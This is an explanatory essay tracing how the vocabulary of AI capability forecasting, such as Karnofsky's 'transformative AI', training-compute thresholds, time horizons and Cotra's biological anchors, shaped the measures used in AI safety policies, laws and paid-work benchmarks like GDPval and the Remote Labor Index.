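# How the vocabulary of AI capability forecasting shaped what AI safety measures

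## How forecasts of AI define their terms, and how to trace their influence

AI capability forecasting predicts when AI systems will be able to do particular things, from passing a hard exam to doing most of today's paid work. AI safety is the neighbouring field that tries to keep such systems from causing serious harm. Forecasters wanted quantities they could plot over time and extrapolate. Testers, AI companies and legislators wanted quantities that would show when a system had become dangerous enough to need stronger precautions. The two groups use several of the same terms. The second group may have taken them from the forecasters, or both may have chosen whatever was easiest to count. The answer matters because a safety rule can depend only on what somebody measures.

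### The parts of a dated forecast

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, describes the usual forecasting method as selecting an indicator, estimating its rate of change and solving for the date on which it crosses a threshold. This method requires a milestone that people would recognise if it arrived, such as an AI system passing next year's bar exam. "AI will be very powerful by 2040" is too vague. The method also requires a quantity with several past measurements, since nobody can extend a trend from a single point. Finally, it requires a rule that matches the milestone to a certain amount of that quantity.

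Test scores can serve as the quantity, but a percentage score cannot rise above 100, so its trend must end there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the best results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose from around 10 percent at first to 37 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Training compute has no such limit. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until it does well on its training data. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers with decimal points. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single NVIDIA A100, a chip widely used for AI, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP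 in a week at its rated speed.

Suppose the quantity now stands at Q₀, doubles every D months, and has to reach Q* for the milestone. The wait is then

D × log₂(Q* / Q₀) months.

Heim and Koessler put the doubling time of training compute at roughly six months, so a tenfold increase, which takes 3.3 doublings, needs about 20 months. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* of 2018 found a doubling time of 3.4 months, which would shorten that to about 11 months. Setting Q* is harder than this arithmetic, because someone has to argue that a given amount of computing would be enough. With a six-month doubling time, an error of a factor of 100 in Q* moves the forecast date by more than three years, even if the trend holds perfectly.

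Outsiders have little to check such arguments against. Costa collected public records on 62 selected systems. Of these, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a time horizon from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which a system is expected to succeed at a stated rate, usually half the time. Only seven systems had both figures, so although the sample is not a census, anyone using it to relate compute to ability would have only seven data points. The gap follows the companies' disclosure habits. Of the 27 closed models, those whose makers do not release the model itself, 19 had no compute estimate, and none of the 35 open models had a time horizon in the sample.

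### A number and a line

Safety tests, company policies and laws need a number that someone can track and a threshold at which action is required, but they don't need a predicted date.

An evaluation is a structured test of an AI system, such as giving it a set of school maths problems and counting the right answers. The score has consequences when it is tied to a capability threshold, a level of ability, fixed in advance, that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies that had published such policies by December 2025, nine of which included capability thresholds. Most of the thresholds are described in words, like Anthropic's.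 METR singles out only two companies, xAI and Magic, for leaning heavily on numerical benchmarks, which are standard test sets with a score. Where a threshold is described in words, someone at the company has to decide which tests and scores would show that a model had reached it.

Legislators have been more willing to set numerical thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, about what 53,000 A100 chips can perform in a week at full speed. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's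 Senate Bill 53 uses the same figure to define the "frontier models" it covers. It lets companies set their own capability thresholds, but requires large developers to publish the ones they use for catastrophic risk.

### What the numbers stand in for

The EU counts arithmetic operations because it cannot measure danger directly. Social scientists would call danger the construct and the number of operations the proxy. A construct is an abstract quantity that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. A proxy is an observable quantity that people measure in its place, as when researchers use income to stand for socioeconomic status. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adds the example of American school districts that judge teachers' effectiveness by changes in pupils' test scores. It also shows how a reasonable proxy can fail in the details of how it is measured.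 Britain's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's income over a rolling month, so someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A maths exam written in difficult English has less of it, because the exam also tests reading. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains the idea with an imaginary test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when told they have failed an exam. The test could measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and one correlation is not enough to tell which, so the psychologist looks for others. If the scores also correlate with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but are almost unrelated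 to career aims, anxiety is the better interpretation.

The ability of a language model is a construct in the same sense, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the psychologists' reasoning to it. Several tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with one another more closely than they agree with tests of other things. Developers of AI tests often skip this work. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 53.4 percent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its target, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics competition that contestants sit without calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with,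 so a high score does not predict how well a model handles large ones.

Training compute is only an indirect measure of the harms regulators worry about. More compute tends to make a model more capable, and more capable models can do more damage, but Heim and Koessler call compute a "crude proxy" for capability and a cruder one for large-scale harm. They recommend using it as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

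A proxy can also replace the judgement that was first used to validate it. Cronbach and Meehl point out that people originally trusted the thermometer because it roughly agreed with their sense of hot and cold. Today people trust the thermometer more than that sense. This is justified because the readings proved more regular than the sensation, and physics eventually explained why mercury expands. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI capability, so the case for trusting a score over the looser judgement behind it is much weaker.

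### Measures that alter their object

The sociologists Espeland and Stevens (1998), in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define commensuration as the comparison of different things according to a common metric. OpenAI's 2018 count did this when it put AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, on the same scale as a translation system, at roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ and 7 × 10²¹ FLOP respectively. The two programs do different tasks, and no test of skill would rank them, but the shared scale lets a reader say that the translation system took more than ten thousand times as much computing and ask how the trend will continue. Readers lose sight of whatever the scale leaves out, such as what the programs are for and who might misuse them. Espeland and Stevens analyse commensuration as a mode of power, and ask what is at stake when people insist that something cannot be put on a common scale.

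Performativity is the stronger idea that a model can change what it describes. MacKenzie (2006) explains in *Is Economics Performative?* that to call economics performative is to argue that it does things as well as describing an outside reality. The standard case is the pricing of options, contracts that give the holder a right to buy or sell an asset later at a price fixed now. MacKenzie and Millo's *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) traces how option theory came to fit prices on the Chicago exchange. Traders used the theory to find mispriced contracts, and the markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate. The sociologist David Stark gave a simpler example in a 2009 lecture, recorded by The Society Pages, in which people are shown a map of how others get from A to B and wear that path into the ground by walking it.

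As the term "performativity" has become popular, its use has become looser. *The modes of performativity* (Unal, Polillo and colleagues, including MacKenzie, 2025) finds 6,741 publications that use the term, and warns against relying on it too heavily. MacKenzie's grades of performativity help make it more precise. In the weakest grade, people merely use a model. In the next, their use has an effect. In the strongest, that effect makes the world more like the model, while in the reverse case, counterperformativity, it makes the world less like the model. A company that mentions time horizons in its safety policy meets the first grade. If it then drops other tests to make room for long tasks, it meets the second. If developers saw a rising trend in task length and trained their models to keep up with it, that would be the strongest grade, because the forecast would have helped make itself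 true.

Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that all of this is ordinary cause and effect. When someone says "I promise", the words are the promise, and that was the original meaning of a performative utterance. A pricing formula changes nothing until people learn it, believe it and act on it. The objection is a good one, and it has a practical use: a claim of influence has to identify the people who carried the idea from one place to another. (A statute comes closer to the promise. A model above 10²⁵ FLOP falls under the EU's presumption of systemic risk because the Act says so.)

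### Telling influence from coincidence

The best evidence that a term has spread from one document to another is a copied definition or number with a citation. This evidence is limited because an official may add a citation to a decision already made, and statutes rarely cite sources.

Chronology can rule out a claim of influence more easily than it can prove one. METR introduced the idea of a company safety policy in 2023, the first one appeared that September, and sixteen companies promised to write their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. This order is consistent with METR's influence but does not establish it. OpenAI was charting training compute in 2018, two years before the best-known forecast based on it, so that forecast cannot be why AI companies began measuring compute.

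Shared people and funding show how an idea could have spread from one group to another. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that began funding work on AI risk around 2015, lists among its staff's writings Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI (AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution), Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast from biological anchors, and Tom Davidson's 2023 study of how fast AI might take over cognitive work. It adds that these are not institutional views. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2018 count, later co-founded Anthropic. METR both proposed the safety policies and produces the time horizons. Such links nearly always exist in a circle this small, so they are weak evidence that an idea actually spread through them.

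Another explanation is that forecasters and evaluators settled on the same measures independently. Researchers had found scaling laws, regular relations between the compute used to train a model and its performance, which made progress look measurable. Both groups may then have chosen compute, and later task length, because they could quantify them. OpenAI gave this reason in 2018, when it wrote that algorithms and data are hard to track while compute is "unusually quantifiable". Much of Heim and Koessler's case to regulators is similar. Compute takes little work to calculate, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and chip suppliers can help to verify it. An official could have chosen compute for those reasons without having read a forecast.

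A choice that convenience does not predict would be evidence against the rival explanation. Philologists show that one scribe copied from another by finding the same mistakes in both manuscripts, and an odd feature shared by two documents is similar evidence of borrowing. One example is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Heim and Koessler think it is a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure, so a company that adopts it has not simply chosen the most convenient measure. Time horizons are also hard to measure, because someone has to establish how long skilled people need for each task. The rival explanation is strongest for raw training compute, but convenience and borrowing can both be true. Forecasters may have chosen compute because it was easy to count, and legislators may have learned of it from them.

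| Year | Term or line | Document or body |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Transformative AI | Karnofsky, for Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | Training compute as the unit of progress | Cotra's biological anchors report |
| 2023 | Speed of AI automation | Davidson's compute-centric framework |
| 2023 | Effective compute; capability thresholds | Anthropic's safety policy |
| 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | US Executive Order 14110 |
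| 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act |
| 2025 | Time horizon | METR |
| 2025 | 10²⁶ operations; published thresholds for catastrophic risk | California Senate Bill 53 |

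## Transformative AI: from a grant-making definition to tests of paid work

The term "transformative AI" began as a way to guide grant-making. In May 2016, as Open Philanthropy was preparing to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation, wrote a blog post defining the kind of AI it had in mind and estimating how likely such AI was. Both the definition and the estimate affected what Open Philanthropy did next.

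### Karnofsky's two definitions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI "roughly and conceptually" as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this left much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition with three clauses, any one of which is enough for a system to qualify.

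The science clause covers AI that could, without human help, do all the scientific work needed to develop another technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition. The wages clause covers AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, as they stood in 2016. It would have to do them unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. The surveillance and weapons clause covers technology that is built around AI and becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

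Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. For instance, AI might satisfy the wages clause without causing a transition if laws and habits kept people in their jobs.

Only the wages clause describes something a tester could check before the event, namely what AI systems can do and what they cost. The other two clauses depend on what people later conclude about the causes of a historic change. The wages clause also fixes the list of tasks as of 2016, so the target doesn't change if new jobs appear or AI lowers the price of old ones.

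### Why the funder chose consequences over abilities

A year earlier, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief Open Philanthropy investigation from 2015, had described the concern differently, referring to systems able to perform many or even all of the cognitive tasks that people perform. A funder cannot judge from that description how much such systems would matter. Open Philanthropy compares causes partly by importance, meaning how many people something affects and how deeply, and it likes to ask what the largest imaginable effect of a cause would be. For US policy, the answer might be a reform worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but for AI, Karnofsky thought the right comparisons were the largest changes in history. Defining AI by its consequences also let him leave aside whether machines would have consciousness or emotions.

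Karnofsky's definition is looser than those of three better-known terms. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can perform any intellectual task a person can. High-level machine intelligence can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it, greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. Karnofsky wanted to include systems that fall short of all three. An AI that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up science enough to transform society, even if it were useless at most other jobs. The broader definition also made transformative AI more likely, since it could arrive in more ways.

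Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI arriving within 20 years, by 2036, at 10 percent or more. He called that figure moderately robust and was highly confident that the chance was at least 1 percent. He had little evidence to work from. A survey of AI researchers by Müller and Bostrom had implied a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence, mostly a harder condition to meet than transformative AI, by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). But Karnofsky suspected that people answered such surveys without much thought. He also found little to extrapolate from. The most relevant work tried to estimate when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain, which is a poor guide to what those computers could do.

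Karnofsky gave more weight to long conversations with three researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who had been listing the main unsolved problems in AI. The list did not look especially long, and none of the problems clearly required decades of trial and error. He acknowledged that the three were close friends of his, early in their careers and not representative of the field. He did not expect to convince outsiders, because most of the conversations were undocumented.

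The 10 percent figure helped to settle how high a priority AI should be. In a companion post that reused the title of the 2015 investigation, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky wrote that AI would probably still be a focus area if the chance within 20 years were negligible, but a lower priority. Instead, he planned to devote more senior staff time to AI that year than to any other focus area. He chose 20 years because philanthropy often takes a long time to produce results, so a funder should treat a window of that length as urgent.

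This forecast had a date but was not based on any measured quantity, so nobody could update it by adding a new data point. It was still good enough for a grant-maker, who only has to rank causes. Open Philanthropy's staff later looked for a suitable quantity, and Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report used training compute.

### Grants, advisers and a later career

The definition's most visible use in a funding decision came in March 2017, when Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wanted to get close to the few organisations in industry that were explicitly trying to build transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers. It thought OpenAI and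 DeepMind fitted this description best.

The 20-year window helps to explain the size of the grant. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI came that soon, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Those organisations received much less. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, after $500,000 in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) lists $1,995,425 for the Future of Humanity Institute.

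The published reasoning is good evidence that the concept shaped the OpenAI grant, but personal ties may also have influenced the decision. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI had also approached Open Philanthropy first, about money for safety research.

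Karnofsky later worked on company safety policies. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recounts working with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea of responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic still uses that name for its own policy. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the work on the policy's third version. A short Harvard University biography, *Holden Karnofsky*, also lists the policy's design as a focus of his job there.

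One person therefore connects the definition to the safety policy of a leading AI company, but this is only weak evidence that the definition influenced the policy. Karnofsky's stated aims were to make companies work urgently on protections, to try out practices that regulators could adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. The policy's basic rule was that a model with certain abilities must have certain protections. A company has to be able to apply such a rule before AI has had historic consequences, so a definition based on those consequences would be of little use.

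### Disagreement over what counts

Many readers took "transformative AI" to mean something smaller than Karnofsky intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, and he attributed this partly to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. On these measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

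In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) objected that authors were using "transformative AI" loosely. They preferred the term to AGI because AI could have extreme effects without resembling a human mind, but they thought the four published definitions they found were all somewhat ambiguous. One required "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without explaining what counts as radical. Another covered everything between a narrow task and superintelligence. Even Karnofsky's comparison with the industrial revolution did not make clear what a comparable change would look like.

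They proposed three levels, all involving change that people could not reverse in practice. Narrowly transformative AI changes a single domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Plain transformative AI changes most of the important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI shifts the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. The scheme makes differences of scale explicit, but Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs at the radical level, so anyone who adopts the scheme has to use his term for something smaller than he meant.

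Another way to reduce the ambiguity was to keep the part of the definition with a number. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an expert survey, defines the term as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. This is close to Karnofsky's wages clause, except that AI must actually have replaced people, not just be capable of doing so.

A later Open Philanthropy guide to its staff's writings describes transformative AI as systems that "could match or surpass human intelligence" and dramatically alter the course of civilisation. This description brings back the comparison with human minds that Karnofsky had tried to avoid. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, still uses the term when offering grants, as in *Capacity-building grants for AI risk*.

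### Testing AI on paid work

In October 2025, two groups published tests that resemble the wages clause because they measure how much paid work AI can do as well as people do.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. An occupation counts as mostly digital if at least 60 percent of its tasks are digital, weighted by measures such as importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request and a finished product.

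Experts in the same occupation rank a model's work against the professional's without labels showing which is which, although Grok occasionally identified itself by name. Each comparison takes more than an hour, and human graders agree with each other 71 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in October 2025 on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of cases.

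*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) builds its test from jobs that freelancers had already finished. The team, mostly from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 freelancers on the marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. Each project consists of the brief, the input files and the work the freelancer produced. The team ruled out 21 of Upwork's 64 categories, such as local photography, which requires physical presence, and search engine optimisation, whose results take time to appear. They also excluded jobs that depend on talking to a client or working in a team. Further checks reduced 550 projects to 240, in fields including product design, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a freelancer 11.5 hours.

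For each project, three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. They take only 11 minutes on average and agree 94 percent of the time, probably because many early failures were obvious. Agents handed in corrupt files, or an eight-second video when the brief called for eight minutes.

The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5 percent, or about six projects. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each reached 2.1 percent.

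In 2025 GPT-5 had a win rate of 39 percent against professionals on GDPval but completed only 1.7 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Part of the gap probably comes from the instructions. GDPval prompts supply the full context of a task, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 struggled to work out what context it needed and did worse. Task length also matters, since models won less often on GDPval tasks that take people longer. The Remote Labor Index also includes much more design, audio and video work, where agents often could not check their output and fix mistakes. Paid work evidently requires several different abilities, so neither percentage is a good estimate of the share of wages that AI could earn.

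### Prices and the word "unaided"

The wages clause also requires AI to do the work at a comparable cost and without help. Both teams collected figures relevant to these conditions.

Mazeika and colleagues calculate what they call autoflation, the fall in the price of the whole set of projects when a buyer uses the cheapest acceptable method for each:

autoflation = 1 − (cost using the cheapest acceptable method) / (cost using only people).

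Suppose one project costs $200 and another $800, and an AI agent can do only the cheaper one, for $20. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $820, so autoflation is 18 percent, even though the agent completed half of the projects. In the real results, the projects that Manus completed were also worth a smaller share of the money than their number suggests: $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 percent, about half its automation rate. A forecaster interested in the share of wages in Karnofsky's definition should prefer the dollar-based figure.

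Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what happens when a professional lets a model try a task, reviews the result and redoes the work if it is not good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's working time, R the time for review, w the model's win rate and H the time the professional would need alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took only about 4.5 minutes, which makes it 90 times as fast as a person if nobody checks its work. With checking, and with 61 percent of the tasks to redo, the total comes to about 360 minutes, and the professional works only 1.12 times as fast as before. The older GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5 percent, slowed the professional down. These estimates are somewhat hard on the models, because a professional would learn to write better requests and review faster, but they also leave out the cost of catastrophic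 mistakes.

### Borrowing or resemblance

Neither paper cites Karnofsky. Patwardhan and colleagues rely on labour economics. They took their descriptions of jobs from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and used a language model to sort the tasks into digital and non-digital, much as Eloundou and colleagues did in 2023. Mazeika and colleagues cite economists' work on automation and a 2025 paper, by some of the same people, that defines AGI in terms of human cognitive abilities.

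OpenAI had a direct link to Karnofsky through the 2017 grant and his seat on its board, but an unusual detail shared with his definition would be better evidence of borrowing. Neither test uses the definition's 2016 base year or its threshold of half of all wages. Economists were weighting work by pay long before 2016, and anyone who wants to know how much of the economy AI could affect is likely to do the same. The tests therefore probably resemble the definition without being derived from it.

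The tests of paid work also resemble the clause about wages, which was the furthest from Karnofsky's main worries. In the companion post he described Open Philanthropy as "tentatively less likely" to work on the economic effects of automation than on misuse or accidents, because he expected those effects to be gradual and less extreme. He included the share of wages in the definition partly as a proxy for broad ability. An AI that could do most jobs would probably be far better than people at some of them, and so would likely satisfy another clause as well.

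### Warning before the event

The thresholds that AI companies set for automated AI research are a narrower counterpart to the science clause. The surveillance and weapons clause is harder to test because it doesn't specify a share of wages or a list of tasks, and tests of freelance or office work don't measure what it describes. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that existing technology already made widespread surveillance possible, and that whether surveillance permanently strengthened authoritarian governments would depend more on politics than on technology. If they are right, a test of the technology alone would miss the more important factor.

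Karnofsky's short definition is harder still to use as a warning. The industrial revolution took roughly a century in Britain, and nobody could have measured its full effect while it was under way. Muehlhauser made the forecast harder to check by explaining that Open Philanthropy did not necessarily expect the full impact to be visible by 2036, but thought there was a decent chance it would be more or less "locked in" by then. On that reading, transformative AI could arrive by 2036 and people might not be able to tell for years. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone defined their levels by potential impact because nobody can be certain in advance how much a given system will change society.

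Patwardhan and colleagues give a similar reason for testing models directly. They regard adoption rates and growth figures as "lagging indicators" of what AI can do, because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy. Karnofsky had also wanted earlier signals, and in 2016 he hoped policy experts and AI researchers would work together to identify signs that particular scenarios were becoming more likely.

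A test score can be such a sign if it moves early enough. The Remote Labor Index's automation rate hardly moved at first, with all the agents in the original study scoring between 0.8 and 2.5 percent. Mazeika and colleagues therefore had evaluators compare the agents' attempts, including failed ones, with one another, and converted their preferences into Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. With the human standard fixed at 1,000, the agents ranged from 411 to 509, and newer models generally did better. The ratings showed progress that the automation rate did not, but they did not show when agents would start to produce acceptable work.

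Even when a score rises early, it is unclear how high it must go before anyone should act. Karnofsky ran into this problem at Anthropic. In May 2025 the company activated stronger safeguards against its models helping people make chemical and biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine that a single threshold could come early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risks, yet late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance.

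## The 2020 biological anchors report: training compute as the unit of progress

Karnofsky had relied on conversations and judgement, but his colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to calculate when transformative AI would arrive. In her four-part draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she asked how much computing it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and in what year somebody could afford that much.

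Cotra quantified the definition of transformative AI by requiring that the model speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3 percent a year to 30 percent. She thought it could do so by replacing people in a wide range of jobs or by taking over the hardest parts of science and engineering.

### From the brain to a training run

The report bases its estimate of a transformative model's size on the human brain. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each carries a signal about once a second. Cotra's central estimate is that this is equivalent to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She assumes a transformative model would need ten times as much, 10¹⁶, because engineers' designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, had compared machines with their natural counterparts and found that the machines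 use roughly 10 to 1,000 times as much energy.

This estimate uses "subjective" seconds, each of which is the amount of work a person would do in one second, however long the computer takes. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 learned from text that a person would need about 3,000 years to read, so its training lasted about 3,000 subjective years.

Cotra then works out how many parameters, or adjustable internal numbers, the model would have. Neural networks in 2020 performed a fairly steady number of operations per parameter, about 30, and dividing 10¹⁶ by that number gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. That is close to the number of synapses in the brain and more than a thousand times the size of GPT-3.

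A larger model needs more training examples. Cotra assumes the number grows as K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants estimated from theory and past experiments. She takes α to be about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples. Each example also takes ten times as much computing, so the whole run takes about 63 times as much. An error in the brain estimate is therefore nearly squared in the final figure.

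### Effective horizon length

Training examples differ in how long the model has to work before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length. For a language model that predicts the next word, it is about one subjective second. For a model that handles customer service calls, it might be as long as a call, and for one that writes novels and is judged only on the finished book, it could be several years.

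Cotra's formula for the computing that training requires is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, H is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds, and K × P^α is the number of horizons, or examples, in the training run.

Cotra applies the formula to a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. Such a model might be between a bee and a mouse in size, with F = 10¹¹ and P = 3 × 10⁹. With K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, it needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples. If each example takes an hour of play, H is 3,600 and the total is about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at Cotra's 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. (The report prints 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but only 3 × 10⁹ gives its stated total.) If the skill takes 1,000 hours to become apparent instead of one, H rises to 3.6 million and, with the rest of the formula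 unchanged, the requirement rises a thousandfold, to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP and $200 billion.

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. The argument for a long horizon starts from how slowly machines learn. OpenAI's Dota program practised for 7,000 subjective years, while professional players need only a few. To pick up new work as fast as a person, a model might first have to learn how to learn. Natural selection seems to have tuned that ability in animals over generations lasting months or years.

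There are also several ways to shorten the horizon. Quick human approval can stand in for distant results, as when adults praise children for brushing their teeth. A model can build a long argument out of short steps, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. The Dota program beat people at games of about 20 minutes with a horizon of only about two minutes.

Most training would probably mix short and long tasks, and the compute estimate depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra considers tasks lasting from one second to 32 years, where a share q of the training goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which requires about 150,000 times as much training compute.

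### Six anchors on one scale

Cotra used three horizon ranges rather than one, and added three other ways of estimating a training requirement from biology. She then gave each of the six a probability of describing the minimum compute needed for training.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
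| Short horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon of about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the human genome, horizon of about 5 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized model, horizon of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
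| None of these | More computing than evolution used | – | 10% |

The evolution figure is the product of about 10¹⁶ seconds and 10²⁵ FLOP per second. Cotra reached the second number by assuming that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the typical one was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system might perform 10,000 FLOP per second. She assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century if it required more computation than evolution's total.

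Cotra set the probabilities by judgement, using some evidence. The lifetime anchor implied that a company might already have been able to train a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. Because no company had done so, she gave that anchor less weight. The genome anchor implied that the model that learns video games should have cost only a few million dollars in 2020. Researchers had tried to build models that learn new skills this way, without much success, and she counted this as substantial evidence against the anchor.

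### Three trends and a date

To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra forecast three things separately. She expected the computing a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and that cost to double every two years until it reached about 1 percent of the largest economy's output. She expected the computing needed for a given result to halve every two to three years as algorithms improved.

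The medium-horizon anchor is a rough example. At Cotra's prices, $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. The anchor's median is 75 million times larger, or a little over 26 doublings. Better algorithms between 2020 and 2025 would supply two of those doublings. After 2025, spending adds 0.5 doublings a year, cheaper chips add 0.4, and better algorithms add about 0.4. At 1.3 doublings a year, the remaining 24 take between 18 and 19 years, which gives a date of about 2044.

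In the full model, the trends level off as they approach their limits, and the median year in which somebody would be able and willing to pay for the training run is 2052. Cotra guessed that the reasons to expect transformative AI before then would roughly cancel out the reasons to expect it later, and rounded the median to 2050.

The separation lets readers disagree with one part and keep the rest. Someone who expects chip prices to stop falling can change that trend without changing the assumptions about the brain, and Cotra published a spreadsheet and a notebook for making such changes. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, estimated some of the same inputs. With their estimates, Cotra's model gives only a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070.

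### The 2022 revision

Two years after the report, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from about 15 to 35 percent. She had chosen 2036 to test Karnofsky's 2016 estimate for the same year.

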